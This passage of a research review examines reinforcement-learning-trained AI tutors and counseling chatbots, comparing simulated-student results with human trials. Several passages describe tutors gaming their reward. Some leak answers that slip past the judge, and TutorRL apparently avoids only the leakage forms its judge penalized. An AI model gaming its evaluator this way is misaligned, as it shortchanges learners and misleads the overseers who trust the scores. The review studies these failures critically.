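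| 4B tutor | Gain on the variant | Leakage | Win rate, MathDial | Win rate, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Trained with a test on the tutored problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |
| Trained with the tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |

The 13 percent in the last row is unreliable. That tutor's reasoning often exceeded the length limit, so 27 percent of its messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't leak anything.

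Removing the gates doubled leakage but hardly changed the student's gain. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two gains, 0.21 to 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.27, mostly overlap. Testing the student without the tutor's words stopped telling from earning more reward than guiding, but didn't make it earn less. The researchers note that a tutor doesn't unlearn a behavior that doesn't reduce its reward. Reinforcement learning changes behavior through differences in reward, so if telling and guiding both earn about 0.24, the tutor can keep whatever habit it started with.

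Telling probably worked as well as guiding because Llama's weights don't change during a dialogue, so all it can carry from the dialogue into the test is the text in front of it. A line it copied from the tutor is as useful as the same line worked out with effort. A person who copies a solution may forget it by the next day, but Llama still has the text during the test. Hiding the tutor's words applies a finding about human memory to a model that doesn't have human memory. The equal gains therefore don't show that telling is harmless for people.

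Much of the gain also seems to come from the student's own attempts. Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained model behind TutorRL, gave away the solution in 93 percent of dialogues, and the student still gained 0.14. Most of the competent tutors in the study scored between 0.19 and 0.29.

The researchers conclude that the gates determine whether the tutor tells, while the new test affects how it teaches. But the third row of the table suggests that the test also affects telling. The tutor in that row trained with both gates and a test that repeated the tutored problem, and it leaked in 47 percent of dialogues instead of 31 percent. When the test repeats the problem, a student who has written down the answer can reuse it, so the tutor gains from any telling that gets past the judge. Testing with a new problem removes most of that gain.

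Each version of the tutor comes from a single training run at the smallest size, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The doubling of leakage is large enough to take seriously, but it's unclear whether training without the gates increased telling or merely preserved it, because the untrained 4B model sent empty messages 70 percent of the time and its 17 percent leakage rate is therefore not a usable baseline.

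### TutorRL's leakage on the new test

The same study retested TutorRL and found leakage in 83 percent of dialogues. In the original study, the versions trained with a penalty leaked in 5 to 25 percent of dialogues.

| | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 29% | 93% |
| TutorRL | 5–25% | 83% |

Most of this increase must come from the change in the test, because the untrained model's figure also rose, from 29 to 93 percent, though the model hadn't changed. The original judge mainly flagged tutors that gave away the answer or all the key steps at once. EDUARDO's rules on giving away a solution are much stricter, and the retest appears to apply them. In the calculator dialogue, for example, TutorRL told the student that the original number "must be 9²" and asked for its value. The original study presented this as good guidance, but under the new rules the tutor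 has done the reasoning and left the student only the arithmetic. The tutor's instructions and the maximum dialogue length also differed between the two studies.

It's also unclear which TutorRL model the researchers retested. The page for the released model, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, doesn't give the penalty used in training, so readers can't match the 83 percent to one figure in the original results.

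Comparing the trained and untrained models within each test is more informative. Training with a penalty removed between a seventh and four fifths of the untrained model's leakage by the original standard, and about a ninth by the stricter one. TutorRL seems to have learned to avoid the forms of leakage that its judge penalized, while keeping many of the others.

TutorRL also did no better than its untrained base on the new problems, with a gain of 0.13 compared with 0.14. This result doesn't depend on how leakage is defined, so it may be the stronger criticism. But the simulated student gains about as much from copying as from reasoning, so it is poorly suited to detecting better teaching.

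By the same standard, EDUARDO's three smaller tutors leaked in 25 to 32 percent of dialogues, and its largest leaked in 9 percent. The largest tutor's base model, Qwen3.8-27B, also leaked in 9 percent, so training didn't reduce its leakage. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with no special training, leaked in 5 and 7 percent.

### What the tutor learned to do

EDUARDO's reward doesn't specify any teaching techniques except those the gates forbid, so the trained tutor's habits show which techniques led to higher reward in this environment. Macina and colleagues classified what the 27-billion-parameter tutor did before and after training in 100 moments from TutorMoments, the benchmark of teachers' decisions.

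| Type of move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praise, check-ins and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The tutor explained less and supplied fewer answers, as the gates required. Its requests for justification more than doubled even though it wasn't instructed to make them, probably because a student that explains a step writes down reasoning it can reuse in the test.

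In one lesson, a student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. Katie's added 2 each time and Tom's doubled. The trained tutor asked for the key difference between them, and the student explained it. The untrained model explained the difference itself and told the student to click answer B.

The researchers emphasize justification, which increased by 13 percentage points, but guiding questions increased by 18. TutorMoments classifies guiding questions as scaffolding and defines them as questions that lead the student toward a specific answer without requiring an independent justification. Earlier in the lesson with Katie's and Tom's sequences, the student had to find the next term of a sequence that starts 2, 6 and triples each time. The trained tutor asked for the second term, then for the rule, then for what to do to 6. The student answered each question but had little to decide.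 A teacher in the TutorMoments study criticized a human tutor for similarly leading a student through every step.

The share of moves that assigned independent work fell to 0 percent. Tutors normally withdraw help as a student improves, and eventually assign a whole problem to see whether the student can solve it alone. The benefit comes over several problems, but each dialogue in EDUARDO covers only one and ends with an automatic test, so assigning independent work earned the tutor no more reward than asking another question.

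A longer training episode could reward this, for example by having the tutor teach five problems before the test. But that would make it harder to trace the result to particular messages, which Adak and colleagues already find difficult in single dialogues. A rubric could instead credit independent work right away, because teachers have reason to expect it to help later. This is a good argument for combining a test, which rewards benefits that appear within the dialogue, with expert criteria, which reward work whose benefits come afterwards.

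Encouragement stayed rare because the simulated student doesn't get discouraged, so praise has no effect on its test results. The gates don't forbid praise either, so the tutor kept its base model's habit, just as the version without gates could keep telling. A child who is close to giving up might need encouragement more than another question.

### Against frontier models, with and without the rubric

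Macina and colleagues also scored the largest tutor and much larger commercial models on those 100 moments. The first figure in each cell is the score with the benchmark's plain prompt, and the second is the score with its detailed prompt, which states what the benchmark measures.

| Tutor | Scaffolding moments | Rigor moments | Avoids excessive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO-27B | 96% → 98% | 44% → 67% | 76% → 86% |
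| Qwen3.8-27B, its untrained base | 60% → 90% | 31% → 60% | 52% → 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% → 98% | 48% → 92% | 67% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% → 92% | 31% → 83% | 75% → 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85% → 94% | 40% → 79% | 71% → 91% |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO scored highest on scaffolding and on avoiding excessive help, but it led Gemini 3.5 Flash by only one or two points. It came second to Claude on rigor. With the detailed prompt, all three commercial models scored higher than EDUARDO on rigor and on avoiding excessive help, and Claude's lead on rigor grew from 4 points to 25.

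EDUARDO's training looks less impressive when the model is compared with its own base model, Qwen3.8-27B. With the detailed prompt alone, the base model scored 60 percent on rigor and 81 percent on avoiding excessive help, both higher than EDUARDO's scores with the plain prompt. Training and the detailed prompt together did better than either alone. As with TherapyGym, a good prompt achieved much of what reinforcement learning did, at almost no cost.

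The training did make the tutor faster, which matters when a student is waiting for a reply. With the plain prompt, EDUARDO used roughly 155 tokens of private reasoning per message, while Claude used about 370 and the untrained base about 970. Some of the reduction comes directly from the discount for long reasoning, but EDUARDO's average is well below the 512 tokens at which the discount begins.

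The detailed prompt changed EDUARDO's mix of moves much less than the base model's. The researchers see this as a sign that good tutoring has become part of the model, but it could also mean that the tutor has become harder to steer. For example, a school that wants its tutor to assign more independent work may find that a prompt can't easily restore a move that training removed.

These scores can't be compared directly with those in the original benchmark by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, because the two studies used different simulated students and judges. The original covered 520 moments, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21 percent on its rigor moments with the plain prompt, less than half its score here.

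### One simulated student, one subject

All four tutors trained with the same frozen student, Llama 3.1 8B, so they may have learned what works on that model. The researchers didn't tell it to act confused, so its mistakes are genuine, but they are a language model's rather than a person's. The largest tutor also did well in TutorMoments, where Gemini 3.7 Flash played the student, so training didn't fit it to Llama alone. But Gemini is also a language model, and Zhang, Ross and colleagues noticed in pilot runs that simulated students tend to learn unnaturally well.

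Scarlatos and colleagues measured how far such simulated students are from real ones in their 2026 study of tutoring dialogues. They gave GPT-4.1 nearly the same instructions as TutorRL's student and had it reply in place of real middle school students. It made the same type of move as the real student, such as giving an answer, only 50 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best simulator they trained on real dialogues.

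Training the simulator on real students' records is therefore an obvious next step, and *StudentSim* tried it in chess. The tutor comments on a bad move that a real student made, a simulator trained on such records chooses a new move, and the reward depends on how much better the new move is. This simulated student is more realistic than EDUARDO's, but it replays the same position right after reading the tutor's comment. The experiment so lacks EDUARDO's main safeguards, which are testing the student on a new problem and hiding the tutor's advice during the test.

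EDUARDO has also been limited to math, where a computer can produce thousands of similar problems and check every answer. The test problems use the same method as the lesson and come immediately after it, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a student could recognize when to use the method a month later. A counseling version could hide the counselor's words and ask simulated clients what they plan to do about their drinking, but there would be no answer key for checking their replies.

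## What happened to real students and clients

EDUARDO learned to tutor from a language model playing a student, so its results don't show how much a person would learn from it. Other researchers have tested AI tutors and counselors on people, but mostly with prompted general-purpose models. None of these trials compared a model trained on a rubric reward with the same model before that training, so their evidence about such rewards is indirect. Some of it is still relevant to choosing which behaviors to reward.

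### A tutor trained to teach

LearnLM is probably the closest thing to a rubric-trained tutor that real students have used. Google trained the 2024 version partly on raters' judgments of how well it followed teaching instructions. It fine-tuned a newer version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, for teaching conversations. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this newer version with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools.

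The students used Eedi in their regular math lessons and got help when they got the first question in a short unit wrong. Of these students, 91 received a prewritten hint about their particular mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned each session to a human tutor or to LearnLM. LearnLM's prompt contained an explanation of the likely misconception and instructions to guide the student with questions without revealing the answer. A human tutor checked each LearnLM message and could rewrite it before the student saw it.

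| Success rate | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints on the first two measures. The last row is a harder test because the next unit covers a new topic that builds on the previous one. On that test, LearnLM was 5.5 points ahead of the human tutors, with a 95 percent credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. This is encouraging, but the true difference could be zero. The trial measured nothing after the next unit.

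The trial also cannot show how much LearnLM's training contributed, because students in its sessions had a Socratic prompt and a qualified teacher as well as a trained model. The teachers approved 76 percent of the drafts with at most two characters changed, but they edited the rest more heavily. An ordinary Gemini model with the same prompt and supervision might have done as well. Some teachers also said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM, which could have improved their own sessions and narrowed the gap.

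The teachers' edits may be more useful to rubric designers than the success rates. In 44 percent of the edits, or about 11 percent of all drafts, the teacher adjusted the pace to avoid frustrating the student. LearnLM would ask students who already had the right answer to explain it, and some of them just wanted to move on. A rubric that gives a point for asking students to explain their answers would reward many of the messages the teachers changed.

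Google later built LearnLM's teaching skills into its main Gemini models and tested them in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 math classes. For about eight weeks, half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons, with students working in pairs on material their teacher had prepared. The other classes had ordinary lessons. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 students took the final test, and dropping out was unrelated to a student's group.

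The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the comparison classes (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Gemini mostly taught in the style a tutoring rubric would reward, asking scaffolding questions in 76 percent of its messages and giving direct solutions in 2 percent. But the comparison classes had no AI, so the trial can't show whether this style caused the gain.

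Students who started with stronger math skills benefited more, with the effect rising by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation of skill. If the average student gained 0.258, a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06, and a student one standard deviation above gained about 0.45. A reward based on average learning gain could favor a tutor that widens such differences.

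### Tutors that hold back

Bastani and colleagues studied GPT-4 with and without safeguards in Turkish high school math classes. The guarded version gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) explains that unrestricted access can improve short-term performance but make students do worse once they lose access. The safeguards reduced this harm. The Turkish study is therefore good evidence against judging a tutor by how well students do while using it. It is weaker evidence for withholding help in itself, because the hints also contained teachers' knowledge of the problems.

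An unrestricted chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, including ordinary ChatGPT with no tutoring prompt or special training. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than students who could not use AI. A week later, the lead was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations).

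Unlike in a typical homework session, both groups had the same limited time, so students couldn't use AI just to finish early. They also knew a test was coming. Most ChatGPT users asked it to explain concepts. The gains seemed to last for these students and fade for those who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, and only 9 percent of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, relied on it mainly to do the work.

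Brender and colleagues compared two ways of prompting the same model, GPT-5, in a graduate robotics course. One tutor answered with Socratic questions, while the other made students improve a vague request before it would answer and offered two rewritten versions they could choose from. Neither tutor was specially trained. The main analysis covers 66 students, who used their assigned tutor in three lab sessions over six weeks.

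The two groups learned about equally in the first two sessions. In the third, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 standard deviations more than the other group, but it had started that session behind.

| Session 3, in standard deviations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic tutor | −0.27 | +0.14 |
| Prompt-refinement tutor | +0.25 | −0.06 |

The Socratic group started 0.52 behind and finished 0.20 ahead, so most of the 0.72 came from closing the initial gap. If its low starting score was partly due to chance, some of the improvement would have happened with either tutor.

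Afterwards, 52 students used a chatbot without either kind of tutoring for a three-week project. Of the 29 who'd had the Socratic tutor, 13 mainly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 in the other group. Project teams with more such students also got higher marks for understanding, though motivation may explain both the questions and the marks.

Students nevertheless rated the Socratic tutor about half a standard deviation lower for helping them learn. A reward based on their approval would have favored the other tutor, whose suggested prompts many students copied and pasted. This fits the earlier finding that people who watch a lesson value withholding answers more than people who take it do. The students' complaints may be partly right, since the Socratic group completed less of its lab work in the first session.

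### Teaching scores and learning gains

A rubric reward is useful only if tutors with higher scores teach better. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) collected both teaching scores and learning gains for a range of AI tutors. The study tested 2,383 adults on questions like those in the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. Participants took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor and then took a second test with new questions. Some had a human tutor by video instead, and others watched unrelated videos. The AI tutors were general-purpose models with short prompts that left most teaching decisions to the model.

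Across all the AI tutors, participants gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between 1.5 and 2 more correct answers out of 27. The difference from human tutors was −0.58 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of −2.18 to 1.03. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call the two equivalent if the interval stayed within about 4 points of zero, which it did. The result held for math questions alone but not for verbal questions alone.

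Expert tutors also compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and a program checked the conversations for six teaching behaviors, such as asking students to explain. Anthropic's Opus models did especially well on these measures, but students who used them didn't learn measurably more.

| Tutor | Average gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 | 12.0 to 16.2 |
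| Opus 4.8 without reasoning | 13.6 | 11.3 to 16.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9 to 15.0 |
| Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

GPT-5.4 mini is a small, fast model, and students disputed its answers to about 11 percent of the math practice problems, more than for any other tutor. Its students still gained about as much as Opus 5's students.

This result is a reason not to treat teaching scores as a measure of learning, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless. With about 160 sessions per tutor, a real difference of less than about 3 points between two tutors could easily go unnoticed. Students also took the test right after the lesson, and good explanations or well-chosen problems might matter more a month later.

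Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped the weaker models. In math sessions, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. Yet across the 12 tutors that taught both subjects, the correlation between reply time and learning gain was practically zero. Learning well may also lead students to send more messages and solve more problems, so faster replies may not have caused the learning.

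The study had no group that practiced alone for an hour. If much of the benefit came from solving problems, as VanLehn and colleagues' review suggests, the tutors' teaching styles could not have affected the result much.

### Smokers who talked to a chatbot

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) tested a counseling chatbot called MIBot on 106 smokers recruited online. MIBot is GPT-4o with a long prompt that engineers and clinicians revised together. They did not train the model further on examples or rubric preferences. Most of the smokers had little confidence that they could quit. They talked to MIBot for about 19 minutes and rated themselves before the conversation, just after it and a week later.

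| Average rating from 0 to 10 | Before | After | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence in succeeding | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness to quit now | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

Confidence rose by 1.7 points over the week. Ali and colleagues made it the main outcome because earlier research links it to successful quitting. Readiness changed by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

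The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise in confidence may have nothing to do with MIBot. The researchers had chosen these participants from a group of 159, mostly because of their low confidence ratings, and anyone who had rated themselves unusually low that day would tend to give a higher rating later. Participants also knew what the study was about and were paid, which may have encouraged optimistic answers. Confidence rose by 1.3 points in a similar study of an earlier, partly scripted version of the chatbot, so the newer version may have added little.

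An automated coder based on GPT-4o then scored the conversations on some standard measures of motivational interviewing. The human sessions in the table come from a public collection of demonstrations.

| | Poor human sessions | Good human sessions | MIBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent statements | 48% | 92% | 98% |
| Reflections per question | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Change talk, as a share of change and sustain talk | 23% | 53% | 59% |

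MIBot's 98 percent is slightly inflated because the coder counted closed questions as MI-consistent, but it still leaves a reward on this measure almost no room for improvement. A rubric reward for a model like GPT-4o would have to target something that a prompt doesn't already achieve.

One candidate is how well clients feel understood. The smokers gave MIBot an average of 42 out of 50 on an empathy questionnaire, while patients in another study gave nurses 46. Only 11 percent gave MIBot full marks, compared with 48 percent for the nurses. MIBot scored poorly on showing interest in the client as a whole person and on helping to make a plan. Talking to a nurse in person differs from typing to a chatbot in many ways, but the result does show that clients can find a chatbot less than perfectly empathetic even when its codes are near-perfect.

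The 59 percent figure for change talk is the result most directly linked to behavior, since a higher share of change talk predicts change in studies of human counselors. But the comparison with the demonstrations is rough, because the clients in the demonstrations had other problems besides smoking and MIBot's clients had volunteered for a study.

Zeng and Nakano (2025), in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, built a GPT-4o system to draw out more change talk. It keeps a record of the client's goals, problems, experiences and plans, and uses it to decide what to ask about next. It relies on prompts and retrieved examples instead of training. In a study with 192 users, the system often asked questions meant to elicit change talk. This result describes the system's behavior, and a client can answer such a question with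 sustain talk.

### Where simulated students differ from real ones

LearnLM models have been tested with both simulated and real students, which allows a rough check on the simulations. In the TutorRL study, LearnLM 2.0 Flash helped a simulated student less than a small model with no tutoring training did, so anyone choosing a tutor by that test would have rejected LearnLM. But in the UK classrooms, a LearnLM model also based on Gemini 2.0 Flash helped 93 percent of students correct their mistake, compared with 65 percent for written hints.

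The two tests differed in many ways. The UK questions were multiple-choice, LearnLM's prompt named the likely misconception, and teachers could fix its messages. Another difference comes from using a simulated student, which depends on the text of the conversation, whereas a 14-year-old who has had similar lessons may need only a good question to remember the method.

The UK teachers' edits also show that real students can get discouraged when a tutor keeps asking questions. A tutor trained on a simulated student that never gets discouraged can't learn when to stop, however well the reward measures the math.

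Real students can also avoid the work. Among the undergraduates who could use AI in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 29 percent asked ChatGPT to draft text for them. A realistic simulator would include students who keep asking for the answer, ignore hints or leave. PEARL's simulator already includes some of this behavior.

A better check would be to have the same tutors teach simulated and real students, then compare how the tutors rank with each group. *StudentBench* provides public data on 13 AI tutors that could supply the real-student results. But those tutors produced such similar gains that even a perfect simulator might not reproduce their order. The check would work better with tutors known to differ a lot, including some deliberately bad ones.

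### Simulated clients who are too easy to persuade

In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) included a deliberately bad counselor. They created 83 client profiles from transcripts of the smokers' conversations with MIBot and used the profiles for two kinds of simulated client.

An ordinary simulated client is given its whole profile from the start and follows one prompt throughout. The new kind, Evoke-Sim, reveals its reasons for and against quitting only when the counselor asks about them appropriately. Before it can commit to a next step, it must express mixed feelings and then produce more change talk (statements in favor of changing) than sustain talk (statements in favor of staying the same). If the counselor pushes for a commitment too early too many times, it ends the conversation.

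Three counselors, all based on GPT-5.2, talked to both kinds of client. The table shows how often the client committed to a next step.

| Counselor | Ordinary simulated client | Evoke-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| Told to persuade and confront | 89% | 0% |
| MIBot's prompt | 94% | 23% |
| MIBot's prompt plus information from the simulator | 100% | 99% |

Ordinary simulated clients agreed to change with almost any counselor, so rewarding a model for their commitments would do little to favor listening over arguing. Real people seem to react differently. In the experiment described by Miller and Rose, problem drinkers resisted much more when counselors tried to persuade them.

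Evoke-Sim separates the counselors far better, but partly because of its design. Its rules make the client respond with a refusal or sustain talk whenever the counselor confronts them, so the confrontational counselor had little chance of succeeding. The best counselor also had an unusual advantage, because it received the simulator's own signals about the state of the conversation. Its 99 percent shows that a counselor with those signals can pass the test.

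An easy client can also inflate scores that are supposed to measure only the counselor. A language-model judge rated the confrontational counselor on the MITI's 1-to-5 scales. Its average rating for cultivating change talk was 3.94 with ordinary clients and 1.06 with Evoke-Sim. The counselor had the same instructions in both cases, so the ordinary clients' agreeable answers probably raised the rating. The empathy rating fell much less, from 1.93 to 1.16. A reward for cultivating change talk therefore depends heavily on the simulated client, even when it comes from an established fidelity scale.

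Both kinds of client also made up facts that were not in their profiles. Another language-model judge flagged this in 55 percent of the ordinary clients' messages and 47 percent of Evoke-Sim's, compared with 7 percent of real smokers' messages. The real figure was bound to be low, because the researchers had extracted the profiles from those smokers' own transcripts. The small drop from 55 to 47 percent is more informative, and suggests that controlling when a client reveals information does little to stop it from making up facts.

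Evoke-Sim's clients may now be too resistant. With MIBot's prompt, their recent messages at the end of the average conversation contained slightly more sustain talk than change talk. Real smokers produced more change talk than sustain talk over their conversations with MIBot. The comparison is imperfect, since the real conversations used GPT-4o and the paid volunteers may have been unusually cooperative. But a counselor trained on Evoke-Sim could learn to spend too long on mixed feelings with a client who is ready to make a plan.

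Zhu and colleagues say further studies must establish whether success with Evoke-Sim predicts success with people. Until then, Evoke-Sim is more useful for identifying bad counselors than for estimating how many clients a good one would help.

### A trial of the reward itself

Testing a rubric reward requires two groups that differ only in whether their tutor had the rubric training. The existing trials varied other things.

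| Trial | AI system | What differed between groups |
|---|---|---|
| The LearnLM team and Eedi | Model fine-tuned for teaching, with a Socratic prompt | Supervised AI, human tutor or written hint |
| Google | Gemini's Guided Learning | Lessons with or without AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary ChatGPT | Access to AI |
| Brender and colleagues | Prompted GPT-5 | Style of tutoring |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Prompted general-purpose models | AI tutor, human tutor or no tutor |
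| Ali and colleagues | Prompted GPT-4o | No comparison group |

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one part of a tutoring system separately in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. All students in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools had the same prompted chatbot. For a random half, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem, based partly on the student's conversations with the chatbot. The others got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. The algorithm did not train the chatbot's messages, so this isn't evidence for a rubric reward, but the same design could be used to test one.

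A study could compare EDUARDO's largest tutor with its base model, Qwen3.8-27B. Half of the students would use each one, with the same practice problems and the same detailed prompt. If the prompts differed, an improvement caused by a better prompt could look like an effect of the training. A third group could use a copy of the base model trained to imitate good dialogues, which would help separate the effect of the reward from that of additional training.

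Researchers should assign each student to one tutor for the whole trial. In the UK study, the same student could have LearnLM one day and a human tutor the next, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect of using either for a long time. Supervisors should intervene only when a message is wrong or harmful. If they rewrote every weak message from both models, they would remove much of the difference the trial was meant to detect.

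The main outcome should be a test on new problems, taken without AI at least a month after the tutoring. An immediate test would also be useful, since the lead in Contractor and Reyes's experiment fell from 7.2 to 3.9 points in a week. Students who stop using their tutor should still take the test. Otherwise, a tutor that drives away frustrated students could look better only because the remaining students are more able.

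Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{d^2}$$

students, where $\rho$ is the correlation between a test before the trial and the final test. For an effect of 0.15, as in Taipei, and a correlation of 0.7, that is about 360 students per group, close to the size of the Taipei study. The benefit of rubric training over a good prompt could well be smaller. An effect of 0.05 would require about 3,200 students per group, and randomizing whole classes would require more.

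A counseling trial could compare two versions of a chatbot like MIBot in the same way, with smoking several months later as the main outcome, ideally confirmed by a breath test. Ali and colleagues plan a randomized trial comparing the chatbot with a simpler digital program. That would show whether the chatbot helps, which is worth knowing first, but not whether training it with a reward would improve it. Safety is a bigger obstacle here than in tutoring. TherapyGym's trained model still missed some crises in simulated sessions, so clinicians would need to monitor the conversations in both groups.

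Human coders who don't know which model wrote which message should also score the transcripts. If the trained model scores higher but its students or clients do no better, the rubric is probably rewarding the wrong things. If the two models score the same, what the trained model learned with simulated people didn't carry over to real ones, so the rubric hasn't had a fair test.
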